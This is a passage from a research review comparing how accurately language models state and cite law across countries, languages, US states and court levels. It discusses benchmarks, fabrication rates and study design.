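How a jurisdiction organizes its law may also matter. Answers about Los Angeles cited 37 different laws, compared with 62 for Sydney and 78 for London. Four Californian codes (Family, Civil, Labor and Penal) account for 57 percent of the citations for Los Angeles, while the four laws cited most for London account for 25 percent. Answers to family questions usually cited the Family Code for Los Angeles, but for London they might cite the Children Act 1989, the Child Support Act 1991 or the Matrimonial Causes Act 1973.

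Having fewer laws to choose from makes it easier to name the right one, and writing about a code gives a model more chances to connect the code's name with the subject. But a code is much longer than an ordinary Act, so finding the right section may be no easier. Most errors concerned sections and their content, since the models hardly ever named a law that did not exist. The number of laws doesn't fit all three cities either, because Sydney's answers drew on fewer laws than London's and were worse. Population correctly predicts the order of two of the three pairs of cities, but not that of Los Angeles and London.

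The origin of the scenarios could also favour Los Angeles. Most people who post on r/legaladvice are American, and deleting a word like "DMV" does not make an American problem universal. People tend to ask about issues that are contentious under their own law, and a problem that one Californian section addresses directly may fall under several English Acts or none. The "no written law" replies give some reassurance, because they were almost as common for Los Angeles as for the other two. But the models have probably also trained on the original posts and their replies, which would mostly discuss American law. Drawing a third of the scenarios from British forums and a third from Australian ones would show how much of the gap depends on where the scenarios come from.

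Curran and colleagues claim an association between fabrication and place, but not a causal link. The contrast between federal and state law suggests that scarcity could be part of the explanation for Sydney. The study offers several possible explanations for the gap between Los Angeles and London, but no way to choose among them.

### When the user doesn't name the place

Every prompt in that study named a city, but real users often forget to. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short topics, such as unemployment insurance, without naming a country. When they asked in English and told the models to give a single answer, 74.5 percent of the replies assumed American law. Without that instruction, the models more often compared several countries or kept to general principles, which is safer but doesn't much help someone who needs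 a specific answer quickly.

Models can make this assumption even when the country is clear. The law firm Allens tested models on Australian law and found that some answers applied another country's law. An American who leaves out the country is less likely to get the wrong country's law, though she may get the wrong state's. The three-city results therefore probably understate the disadvantage of living outside the United States.

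### Comparisons of other countries

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CrossLex*, also compare how the same problem is resolved under different laws, here those of China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China the purchase may depend on a guardian's later approval, in California the buyer may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a legal representative's consent before or after. They wrote 385 such sets of facts and tested 17 models on them with multiple-choice questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models when each question named one jurisdiction.

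| Model | Developer | China | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google (US) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta (US) | 95 | 97 | 96 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) | 96 | 86 | 73 |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba (China) | 95 | 90 | 57 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Alibaba (China) | 89 | 54 | 38 |

All 13 models from Chinese developers did worst on German law, some by a wide margin, while the four American models did about equally well on all three jurisdictions. Model size may explain some of this difference, since all the smallest models are Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro is many times larger than Llama 3.3 70B and still did much worse on German law. A likely reason is that the developers trained on different mixtures of text. If so, one model can have seen much more text about a given legal system than another.

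The near-perfect scores at the top are little help in judging whether a gap remains, because Yang and colleagues kept a question only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all agreed on the answer and cited suitable law for it. Lawyers then reviewed the remaining questions. This selection removes many questions that strong models would have failed, including any that were hard only when asked about Germany.

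The models did much worse on citations than on answers. Yang and colleagues scored how closely a model's citations matched a reference list, with 100 for an exact match. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every single-jurisdiction question correctly but scored 46 for its citations. The highest citation score was 68, from GLM-5.2. Citation quality also varied among the three legal systems. These scores don't measure how often models fabricate law, because a model also loses points for leaving out a listed provision or citing a real one that is not on the list.

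In the hardest task, the models had to match three conclusions to the three jurisdictions. Claude Opus 4.8 got all three right 87 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6 only 44 percent. Yang and colleagues see this as difficulty in keeping legal systems apart, but some of GPT-5.6's failures may come from the format of its answers. Scored separately on each jurisdiction, it was right only 47 to 51 percent of the time, so when it failed, it usually failed on all three. If it had only swapped two jurisdictions, it would still have got the third right.

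*Mind the Gap* (2026), led by Manrique, gave five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed-book test of Latin American law. The test has 458 multiple-choice questions in the style of bar exams: 302 from Bolivia, 115 from Colombia and 41 from Puerto Rico. The best model answered 79.7 percent correctly, even though the questions were public and the models may well have trained on them. Performance varied sharply among the three jurisdictions, and administrative law was the hardest subject, at 60 percent.

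These differences are hard to interpret because each jurisdiction has its own questions. If models do worse on Bolivia's, they may know less Bolivian law, or the questions may be harder. The functional method avoids this problem. The Puerto Rico sample also has only 41 questions, so a score of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

Multiple-choice questions also give a model little room to fabricate, because the possible answers are supplied. In the later Colombian benchmark by Manrique and colleagues, the best multiple-choice score was 0.905 out of 1, but when the models had to write their own answers, none scored above 0.451 for correctness. Seven of the ten hardest written-answer questions asked only for an exact fact, and four of those seven asked for an article number from the same 2022 law on conciliation. The two formats ranked the models almost identically,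 so bar-exam scores are good for comparing models, though they are a poor measure of how often a model will miscite the law.

Tests of a single country's law are even harder to compare. OpenAI's o1 got the top mark, 6.4 out of 10, in Linklaters' *The LinksAI English law benchmark (Version 2)*. That mark depends on the firm's own questions and grading, and there is no Kenyan or Bolivian version to compare it with. Alrajeh's test covers both Saudi and EU law, but it also varies the language of the questions.

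### Very small states

Puerto Rico, with about 3 million people, is the smallest place in any of these comparisons and the only one in the Caribbean. Apparently, no published test measures fabricated law for any independent Caribbean country, Pacific island state, or small African or Baltic state.

The evidence for Africa is mostly news reports of individual cases. TechCabal's *Kenya’s Supreme Court warns against AI use after lawyers submit fake citations* (2025) reports a Kenyan judge's account of a submission in which every authority was fictitious. In a South African case described in The Conversation's *South African lawyers learn hard lesson in AI fiction* (2025), only two of the nine authorities were genuine. These cases show that fabricated citations reach African courts, but they can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many lawyers used a chatbot and either got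 correct citations or caught the mistakes in time. A country may have few reported cases because chatbots are accurate about its law or because its courts rarely check citations.

Several benchmarks cover relevant places but don't measure how often models fabricate law. Ovcharov includes Lithuania, but the models mostly had to classify court decisions that he gave them. When the task was to name the type of court, a simple keyword search could find the answer in the Lithuanian decision about half the time, so a model can do well without remembering any Lithuanian law. He left out Latvia because its court registry lacks the necessary data fields. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (Lillepalu and Alumäe, 2025) tests general and specialist knowledge, grammar and summarization, and was not designed to measure legal citations. *Multi-Hall-SA* (Ralethe and Buys, 2026) uses government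 texts in English and four South African languages, but it measures how well hallucinations can be detected, not how often models produce them.

Tests of law in other less-studied places have been too narrow to fill the gap. A survey, *Exploring the Nexus of Large Language Models and Legal Systems* (2024), describes a chatbot for Palestinian law that answered 82 percent of 50 questions correctly, but the survey gives no separate count of fabrications. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025) comes closest. In that study, experts checked answers to real legal questions from Bangladesh for invented information and other faults. But Bangladesh is one of the world's most populous countries, and the study doesn't compare it with another country.

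It would be a guess to extend the trend from Los Angeles to Sydney as far as Tonga or Saint Lucia. Many small common-law states took their statutes from England, Australia or New Zealand, so a model drawing on the parent statute might get the rule right but the section number wrong. Its answers would then contain many wrong citations but fewer misstatements of the law. Where the local parliament has since changed the rule, the model would confidently state the old one.

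The functional method could settle this with fairly little work, since the Australian team needed only 100 scenarios and two lawyers. But the team also needed to find the current text of the cited laws online. In a country that doesn't publish its statutes as amended, a lawyer would have to check each answer against paper gazettes, and often could not tell an invented section from a real one that is missing from the web.

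## Whether the gap follows the law or the language of the question

People in the least-tested countries would mostly ask about their own law in their own language. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* tested four models on 250 questions from a Bangladeshi Facebook group and found fabricated court cases among the answers. Because the test covered one legal system in one language, it can't show whether the law or the language caused the fabrications.

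A two-by-two design can show whether the gap follows the law or the language. Researchers ask a model about one well-documented law and one thinly documented law, each in two languages. The hypothetical scores below show what to expect under three explanations.

| Percent correct (hypothetical) | Only the law matters | Only the language matters | Each makes the other worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-documented law, large language | 95 | 95 | 95 |
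| Well-documented law, small language | 95 | 60 | 85 |
| Thinly documented law, large language | 40 | 95 | 60 |
| Thinly documented law, small language | 40 | 60 | 20 |

The first row has better results than the last in every column, but comparing only English questions about a famous law with local-language questions about a local one can't show whether the law or the language causes the gap. The two middle rows make it possible to separate the two effects. In the last column, switching from English to the local language lowers the score by 10 points on the famous law and 40 on the obscure one. This could happen if a model that has only partly learned a rule can produce it only in the language in which it learned it.

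### Two data protection laws in Arabic and English

Alrajeh applied this design to the GDPR and the Saudi data law, which both regulate consent, data breaches, transfers abroad and penalties. Each law has 60 questions, and every question has an Arabic and an English version:

- 24 ask directly which article governs a matter, such as sending data abroad (Article 29 of the Saudi law).
- 18 name an article and ask whether it governs a given matter. Half of these are false-premise questions.
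- 18 are traps, which ask for an article that does not exist.

The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash on Google's free tier, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, and two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last two columns combine both laws and all question types.

| Model | GDPR, direct questions | Saudi law, direct questions | Everything in English | Everything in Arabic |
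|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 40 | 76 | 65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94 | 7 | 55 | 64 |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 100 | 13 | 63 | 58 |

Across all question types, the models scored 47 to 60 points higher on the GDPR than on the Saudi law. Scores differed by only 5 to 11 points between languages, and GPT-OSS did better in Arabic while the other two models did better in English. When the models are weighted by their number of answers, the average language difference is close to zero, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

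The models were nearly perfect on the GDPR in Arabic too. The EU publishes the regulation in 24 official languages, and Arabic isn't one of them, so the models probably learned most of what they know about it from European languages. They could still use that knowledge to answer in Arabic. A general inability to understand legal questions in Arabic therefore doesn't explain their problems with the Saudi law.

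However, the direct questions could show little effect of language. A model that gets nearly every GDPR question right in Arabic can hardly do better in English. A score of 7 percent on the Saudi law also can't fall much, since picking one of its 42 remaining articles at random would score about 2 percent. A language effect would be easiest to see with a law that the models half know, and only Gemini, with 40 percent on the Saudi law, comes close to that.

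Combining the two laws also dilutes any language effect. If language makes no difference on the GDPR, then GPT-OSS's 9-point gap implies a gap of about 18 points on the Saudi law, in favour of Arabic. Gemini's would be about 22 points in favour of English, but Gemini gave fewer than 30 answers about the Saudi law. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance, and they don't suggest a general penalty for asking in Arabic. But a moderate penalty for one model could have gone unnoticed.

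The design also varies only the language of the question, not the language of the law. The official text of the Saudi law is in Arabic, and so, presumably, is much of the commentary on it. If models learn less from a page of Arabic than from a page of English, they would do badly on the Saudi law whether the question was in Arabic or English, which is the pattern Alrajeh found. Adding a third law, Egypt's Civil Code, could test this. It dates from 1948 and has decades of Arabic commentary, so a model that learns well from Arabic should know it fairly well.

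### Articles that do not exist

The trap questions test whether a model will acknowledge that a law contains no answer. Some ask which article caps data retention at five years or fixes compensation at 500 euros. Others ask which article of the Saudi law grants a right that appears in the GDPR, such as the right to move one's data to another company. The models correctly replied that there was no such article on 89 percent of GDPR traps but only 50 percent of Saudi traps, and they cited an article in nearly all the other Saudi cases. The fabrication rate was again about the same in both languages, at 30 percent for questions in English and 31 percent for questions in Arabic.

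So the models abstained less on the law they knew less well, when a user would want them to abstain more. This may be because recognizing a trap takes knowledge of the whole law. Someone who knows all the GDPR's articles can tell that none of them fixes compensation at 500 euros, but they couldn't rule out such an article in a law they only half remember.

The worst results came from questions about deadlines that appear only in the Saudi implementing regulations, such as the 72 hours for reporting a data breach. In six of nine answers (67 percent), the models wrongly attributed the deadline to an article of the statute. The deadline itself is real, so someone who checked only the number of hours would miss the error. Saudi Arabia repealed Article 32 of the law in 2023, but two of four answers still described what it provides. Both samples are far too small for a reliable rate.

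On false-premise questions, the models accepted the wrong article in 19 percent of 52 answers and rejected it in 63 percent. They confirmed correct pairings only 58 percent of the time. Alrajeh interprets these results as a sign of partial knowledge, though a model that tended to answer "no" would show the same pattern.

The many near misses among the wrong article numbers are better evidence of partial knowledge. The models' wrong answers were within three articles of the correct one 40 percent of the time. Random wrong guesses would be that close at most about 14 percent of the time, so the models seem to have learned roughly where in the law a subject comes up. As well as overusing Article 13, they wrongly cited Article 7, on when a service may depend on consent, ten times.

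The models did not, however, borrow article numbers from the GDPR. Fifteen answers concerned rights with a well-known GDPR article, such as Article 20 on moving data, and none used the GDPR's number. This counts against the idea that models substitute a famous law for an obscure one, at least when the question names the law. It also makes the errors harder to notice, since a Saudi lawyer might recognize a GDPR number but has no reason to suspect a plausible Saudi one, especially when the answer comes with high confidence.

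### What the Saudi comparison leaves open

Alrajeh planned 720 answers but got 372 because the free services limit daily use. Gemini gave only 55 of its planned 240. The missing answers probably don't bias the results, since Alrajeh asked the questions in random order and the answers are spread evenly over the two laws and languages, but they make the estimates less precise.

One person prepared and checked the correct answers. This matters most for the trap questions, where the correct answer is that no article applies, because a second lawyer might think an article covers the matter in other words. Relabelling a few trap questions would change the abstention rates somewhat but would hardly affect the results on the direct questions, where the gap between the laws is widest.

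A bigger problem is that the laws differ in age as well as place. Models might do as badly on a little-discussed EU regulation from 2023, and better on an old Saudi statute. Alrajeh's results therefore point to the law as the source of the errors, but they don't show whether its country, its age or its division into statute and regulations causes them. All three could reduce the amount of training text about the law, so scarce data remains the simplest explanation. The models tested were also modest for mid-2026.

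### When the language decides which law applies

Every question in Alrajeh's test named the law. If a question names neither a law nor a country, its language can affect which country's law the model applies. Wang and Suresh asked the seven models about their 60 topics in Chinese as well as English. When they asked for a single answer, 53 percent of the replies in Chinese assumed Chinese law, while about three-quarters of those in English assumed American law. Language shifted all seven models' answers in the same direction, whether the developer was American or Chinese.

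A Chinese-speaking worker in Germany who asks about unemployment insurance could therefore get a fluent account of China's rules. Wang and Suresh don't attribute the whole difference to language, because translation may slightly change a question's meaning and a company may add hidden instructions about the user's location. But immigrants face the same practical risk either way. Naming the country in the question should prevent most of these errors, but it wouldn't help if the model never learned that country's law.

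### One law in several languages

A larger test comes from Taiwan, though it covers only one legal system. *TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) collects multiple-choice questions from official exams for lawyers, police officers, civil servants and others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the 2,727 questions from 2024 from the Traditional Chinese used in Taiwan into English and into the Simplified Chinese used in mainland China. GPT-4o got 66 percent right in the original and a similar share in each translation.

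The averages are similar, but the results differ between subjects. In English, GPT-4o did better on a law that requires officials to declare their property, which Chen and colleagues suggest is because the law draws on American ethics legislation, whose terms have exact English equivalents. It did worse in English on tax, border control, disability rights and labour disputes, where answers often depend on a number specific to Taiwan. The translation into Simplified Chinese tended to replace formal legal terms with everyday ones, which seems to have improved results on estate and gift tax but worsened them on land rights.

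These patterns fit the idea that language matters most for rules a model barely knows. But most of the 781 Taiwanese laws in the full set of exams have four questions or fewer, so scores on some laws would rise or fall by chance. Translation errors could also explain part of the change.

Similar exam scores also don't show that citations would be equally accurate in every language. When Chen and colleagues gave models the facts of Taiwanese criminal cases and asked which provisions applied, only 2 percent of GPT-4o's citations were correct and 24 percent were of provisions that don't exist. They ran this test only in Chinese. *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (Nguyen, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) found that a search tool retrieved slightly fewer of the relevant articles when the question was in English than when it was in Vietnamese.

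Models do clearly better in English on some legal benchmarks. *BhashaBench V1* (2025) reports that models generally did better on English than on Hindi material in Indian law, as they did in agriculture, finance and traditional medicine. In *LEXam* (2025), which uses Swiss law exams, Gemini chose the right answer from 32 options 49.6 percent of the time in English and 27.6 percent in German.

But such a gap may only mean that one set of questions was harder, unless the two sets are translations of each other. This seems likely for *LEXam*. Gemini scored 49.6 percent on both the English questions and the interdisciplinary ones, compared with 12.4 percent in public law, so the English questions may largely be the interdisciplinary ones. Gemini would then score lower in German because the German exams cover harder subjects.

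*Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) reports more mixed results for Llama and Gemini. Results in English were steadier but not always more accurate, and models tended to do better in languages whose sentence structure resembles that of English. If sentence structure matters as well as the amount of text in a language, two equally small languages could have quite different error rates.

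### Fabrication across languages outside law

Researchers who study models' general knowledge disagree about whether models fabricate more in languages with less text. In *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*, Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024) had models write biographies in 19 languages and compared them with Wikipedia. Fabrication rates varied by language, especially between languages with a lot of text and those with little.

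ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, found no such relationship. They put 51,133 questions in 30 languages to 11 small open-weight models and measured the share of words (strictly, of tokens, which are words or pieces of words) that were fabricated. This share was unrelated either to a language's share of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, or to the size of its Wikipedia. It was lowest in Sindhi, at 5.8 percent, although the Sindhi Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles. Hebrew had the highest rate, 16.8 percent.

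Nobody could check that many answers by hand, so ul Islam and colleagues trained another model to detect fabrications and corrected for its mistakes:

fabrication rate = (precision × words flagged) / (recall × total words)

Precision is the share of flagged words that are fabricated, and recall is the share of fabricated words that the detector flags. Suppose the detector flags 100 words out of 1,000, with a precision of 60 percent and a recall of 75 percent. Then 60 of the flagged words are fabricated. Those 60 are three-quarters of all the fabricated words, so there are 80 in total, and the fabrication rate is 8 percent.

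The correction's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the two estimates. People checked the detector in Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, all of which have plenty of text. For the other 25 languages, including Sindhi, ul Islam and colleagues relied on errors that GPT-4 had deliberately inserted. In the five languages with both kinds of check, the resulting rates were strongly correlated, but this doesn't establish that the method works as well in Sindhi.

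The questions also differed between languages, because each set came from that language's Wikipedia. If the Sindhi articles covered better-known subjects than the Hebrew ones, this could hide a language effect. The rate also includes only errors in what a model writes, not what it leaves out. The models wrote longer answers in the languages they handled better, so a short, vague answer in Sindhi could score well without being useful.

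*So, How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate on Low-Resource Languages?* (Trivedi, Shaikh and Sharma, 2026) tested four models in Burmese with 99 questions about mpox, a viral disease. It counted an answer as a hallucination if an automatic check found that it contradicted the reference answer. SeaLLM, a small model for Southeast Asian languages, had one of the lowest hallucination rates, at about 5 percent with no examples in the prompt, but 40 to 50 percent of its answers were very generic. Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from 19 percent to 6 percent when the prompt contained worked examples, so a hallucination rate for Burmese depends heavily on the prompt.

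Trivedi and colleagues also asked three models 50 questions in Armenian. When the models weren't given the background paragraph that contained the answer, the rates were 32 percent for Llama 3.1 70B, 42 percent for Gemini 2.5 and 56 percent for HyGPT, a model trained for Armenian. But human reviewers judged 11 of the Llama answers marked as contradictions to be true. Neither test had an English version, so the results show that models make mistakes in Armenian and Burmese, but not whether they make more than in English.

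Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, found that models added unsupported content much more often in less-used languages. They gave five models Wikipedia passages in English, German, Danish and Icelandic, with questions that the passages answered. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, added something unsupported in 3 percent of its English answers, 6 percent of the German, 8 percent of the Danish and 19 percent of the Icelandic. The smallest did so in 7 percent of its English answers and 60 percent of the Icelandic.

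This doesn't directly contradict ul Islam and colleagues, because reading a passage is a different task from answering from memory. Thoresen and Smart also acknowledge that their detector may raise more false alarms in Icelandic. Software splits Icelandic words into more pieces, which gives the detector more chances to flag something. Still, the Icelandic rates are high enough to make it doubtful that models handle all languages equally well.

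### Why a small language may be different

Tajik, the state language of Tajikistan, has far less online text than Arabic, and in two tests small models did much worse in Tajik than in a larger language on the same material. *Saidzoda-Tajik-LFM-2.6B* (2026) tested a model that turns requests into commands for a computer system, and it got 77 percent of the commands exactly right in English and 21 percent in Tajik. *Saidzoda-Tajik-EmbeddingGemma-300M* (2026) tested a search model, which found the right passage among its top ten results for 99 percent of questions in Russian and 70 percent in Tajik.

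The search model could represent every letter of the Tajik alphabet, but it had evidently seen too little Tajik. Its score rose to 93 percent after its developers trained it further on 235,140 pairs of questions and passages, mostly with machine-written Tajik questions. A model as weak in Tajik as the original would make mistakes about any law, including the GDPR, when asked in Tajik.

These models are tiny, with 2.6 billion and 300 million parameters, and the best chatbots probably read Tajik much better. *SwiLTra-Bench* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet translated Swiss legal texts very well even from Romansh, which has fewer than 50,000 speakers in Switzerland. All the models did worse when they had to write Romansh, some of them much worse.

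This suggests that language may affect some kinds of fabrication more than others. A section number is the same in every language, so a model that reads Romansh well but writes it badly could cite the right provision and still misstate what it requires. A test like Alrajeh's, which scores only article numbers, would not detect that error. Romansh may also be unusually easy for a small language because it is related to Italian and French, and models may have more difficulty with Tok Pisin.

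### What a larger test would need

When a question names the law and is asked in a widely used language, the evidence favours scarce data over the language barrier as the explanation for the gap. Alrajeh found a gap between the laws that is too large to be due to chance or a few disputed answers, and language had little overall effect on Taiwan's exam results. The question is still open for very small languages, because apparently nobody has run a two-by-two test of legal citations in such a language.

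Places with laws in several languages would suit such a test. Hong Kong had translated all its statutes into Chinese by July 1997, and *Solving the Unsolvable* (2025) explains that the Chinese and English texts have had equal legal status since a 1987 amendment. A researcher could choose one famous and one obscure Hong Kong statute of about the same age and ask a model about both in Chinese and English. This would vary the amount of commentary while keeping the jurisdiction, the age of the law and its official languages the same.

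Wales could provide the same test for a much smaller language, since its parliament makes laws in Welsh and English. The two texts have equal status, and Senedd Research's *Resurrecting Welsh as a legal language* describes the Law Commission's conclusion that a reader has to consider both to understand the law, so a grader would need to consider both too. Quebec and Ireland also have laws in two languages, but no published test appears to measure fabricated citations in any of these places or in the Basque Country. Ethiopia may be the most useful candidate, because its federal gazette prints new laws in Amharic and English, and many Amharic speakers can't use a chatbot in English instead.

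The test would also need more questions. If a model gets about half of them right, the number needed in each language for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference *d* is roughly

*n* ≈ 3.9/*d*²

The test would need about 400 questions to detect a difference of 10 points and about 1,600 to detect 5 points, though somewhat fewer if it asked the same questions in both languages. Each law needs that many questions of its own, because a penalty that affects only the obscure law would appear half as large if the researcher pooled the two. Each law would therefore have to be long enough to supply the questions, or the test would need several laws of each kind. Native speakers should write some of the questions from scratch, since a careful translation of a lawyer's English may be easier for a model than the way a tenant in Addis Ababa would describe her problem.

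## Local law, lower courts and specialist regulation

The United States probably has more legal text online than any other country, nearly all of it in English. But little of that text concerns a trial judge's ruling in a minor dispute or a county's rules on keeping chickens. The scarcity view therefore predicts more mistakes about obscure American law than about well-known American law, even though the country and the language are the same.

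### Famous and obscure court cases

In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues provided the first systematic evidence. They drew 5,000 cases from each of three levels of US federal court: the Supreme Court, the appeals courts below it, and the district courts, where trials take place. They asked four models from 2023, all long superseded (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2), more than 800,000 questions. These ranged from which court decided a case to what its central holding was (the legal principle it stands for). On questions whose answers could be checked against a database, GPT-4 was wrong 58 percent of the time and Llama 2 88 percent.

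Dahl and colleagues distinguish three kinds of conflict: an answer can conflict with the user's prompt, with the model's training text or with the facts of the world. They measured only conflicts with the facts, because the others can be harmless. For example, a lawyer might want a novel legal argument even if it has no basis in the training text.

Across all the questions combined, models did best on the Supreme Court and worst on the district courts. The pattern is less consistent for individual questions. The table gives GPT-4's error rates when the prompt contained no worked examples.

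| Question | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 95% | 92% |
| What is the citation? | 62% | 73% | 61% |
| What is the central holding? | at least 60% | at least 83% | at least 77% |

The first row exaggerates the gap because the citation in the prompt names a series of law reports, and one series contains only Supreme Court cases. For lower-court cases, the model had to choose among 13 appeals courts or 94 district courts. The question about the author has a similar problem, since far fewer judges have sat on the Supreme Court than on the lower courts.

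The question about the holding has no short list of possible answers, so Dahl and colleagues asked it twice and had GPT-4 check whether the two answers contradicted each other. If they did, at least one was false. This method misses any error that a model repeats, so the true error rates may be higher. With only 100 cases per level, chance could easily explain the difference between the appeals and district courts, but probably not the gap between those courts and the Supreme Court.

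Citations are an exception to this pattern. When the prompt included worked examples, GPT-4 got the citation wrong for 69 percent of Supreme Court cases but only 27 percent of district court cases. Refusals counted as non-fabrications, so the district court rate may be lower because GPT-4 declined more often on obscure cases, although Dahl and colleagues describe refusals as generally rare.

Comparing Supreme Court cases with one another avoids the differences between courts. Dahl and colleagues ranked these cases by PageRank, which scores a case higher when many other important cases cite it. Fabrication fell as prominence rose, and for three of the four models it fell much more steeply in the top tenth. Models also made the most mistakes about the oldest and newest cases and the fewest about those from 1953 to 1969. The mistakes about the newest cases also fit the scarcity view, because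 lawyers had had less time to write about them.

Regional differences were smaller. Rates for the appeals courts ranged from roughly 68 to 76 percent. Some of the lowest were for the courts that cover California and New York, and rates were generally higher in the middle of the country. But models did worst on the court for Washington, D.C., which lawyers generally consider the most influential of the 13.

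### Recalling citations from memory

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated case citations did not consistently fall. GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tests 21 models, closed-book, on 23,646 questions built from 1,000 American court opinions of the past decade. In the hardest tasks, the model reads a lawyer's description of a client's problem and must list the authorities the court cited in the real case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, with 6.8 out of 100. It did no better when the prompt supplied a few of the citations and asked for the rest.

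The score is twice the number of matches divided by the combined length of the model's list and the court's list. If the court cited 15 cases and the model names five, one of which is on the court's list, the score is 2 × 1/(5 + 15), or 10 out of 100. The score would be the same whether the other four cases were invented or were real and supported the argument equally well. One question concerns a passenger in New Jersey whose car the police searched without a warrant. The court cited at least 13 authorities, and few lawyers would name the same 13 from memory.

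As with the citation scores in *CrossLex*, a low score therefore doesn't measure how often a model fabricates law. Reviewers sorted a sample of unmatched citations into invented, garbled, irrelevant and potentially relevant ones, but the paper doesn't report how many fell into each group. Models rarely abstained. When an answer scored 40 or less, 20 of the 21 models named specific authorities more than 94 percent of the time.

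Chen, Yin and Zhou give no results by court, state or prominence, so their benchmark can't yet show whether models do worse on obscure cases. The New Jersey court cited several of its own state's decisions along with *Terry v. Ohio*, a famous 1968 Supreme Court case on police searches. Regrouping the existing answers for all 1,000 opinions could show whether models recall landmark cases more often than local ones, though the scores are so low that any difference would be small.

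### The same question in every state

Dahl and colleagues suggest that models might know California law better than Wyoming law, but they tested only federal cases. The states suit the functional method because they all have to deal with evictions, unemployment and health insurance. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, turned a database of eviction laws into 6,853 yes/no questions, such as whether a corporate landlord must have an attorney. According to *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026), the questions cover 226 provisions in 48 jurisdictions, and the answer varies by jurisdiction for 183 of them. General knowledge of landlord law is therefore not enough to answer all the questions correctly.

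Yes/no tests measure accuracy, which counts both invented rules and missed rules as errors. Only the first kind, such as answering that Ohio has a rule when it doesn't, is fabrication. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, tested models on tables in which lawyers at the US Department of Labor compare the states' unemployment insurance laws. The table below shows closed-book results for three models from 2024. The two error columns follow from the paper's reported precision and recall.

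| Model | Correct | Affirmed a rule that does not exist | Missed a rule that exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 39% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 53% | 33% | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56% | 7% | 37% |

The models were about equally accurate, but GPT-4o mini affirmed nonexistent rules almost six times as often as Gemini. On unemployment law, none of them did much better than always answering "no", which would have been right about 58 percent of the time.

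Giving models the relevant statutes and regulations helped most in less populous states. The gain was 30 points in Idaho and 5 in California, and its correlation with population across the states was −0.40. The scarcity view predicts this, because a model that already knows a state's law has less to gain from reading it. Without the supplied texts, however, scores were lowest for Louisiana and highest for Mississippi, which has fewer people than Louisiana.

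These state scores also depend on how many rules each state has. They combine precision and recall, so a model that always answers yes would score 46 in a state where 30 percent of the correct answers are yes, and 75 in a state where 60 percent are. Some of the variation may therefore come from differences in the states' laws rather than in how well the models answer questions about them.

Even the Labor Department's tables are incomplete. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) used them to test STARA, a statutory search tool that some of the team had helped develop. STARA returned 181 rules that the tables lacked, and 135 of them were real. Correcting for these raised its accuracy from 83 to 92 percent. So a test of poorly documented law can count a correct answer as a fabrication if the experts who wrote the answer key missed the rule.

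Afane and colleagues also tested two commercial products, Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI, which scored 58 and 64 percent without that correction. Westlaw AI incorrectly answered yes for 20 states when asked whether a state may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits. For Alaska, it cited real sections on food stamp debts and child support that grant no such power.

*Right Number, Wrong State?* (Feng, 2026) tested for misstated content more directly and with newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Feng asked for the income limits for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, in the 50 states and Washington, D.C. The models had no search and used little or no step-by-step reasoning. They gave the right limit 57 to 59 percent of the time for pregnant women, 48 to 68 percent for infants, and only 21 to 28 percent for parents. Some of the other answers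 differed from the correct limit only by including or omitting a standard five-point adjustment, so they weren't really fabrications.

Some wrong answers were another state's number, as when GPT-5.6 Sol gave Maryland's figure for pregnant women when asked about Louisiana. Such mix-ups are easy to overcount. For example, Claude put the limit for parents in Oklahoma at 41 percent of the federal poverty level, which is Iowa's current limit but was also Oklahoma's in 2018. If every match with another state counts, Claude made 37 consistent substitutions in 153 questions and GPT made 47. After Feng excluded answers that matched the state's own current or past figures, 10 and 25 remained. Models therefore seem to mix up states, although they didn't use the GDPR's article numbers for the Saudi data law. Feng doesn't compare large states with small ones.

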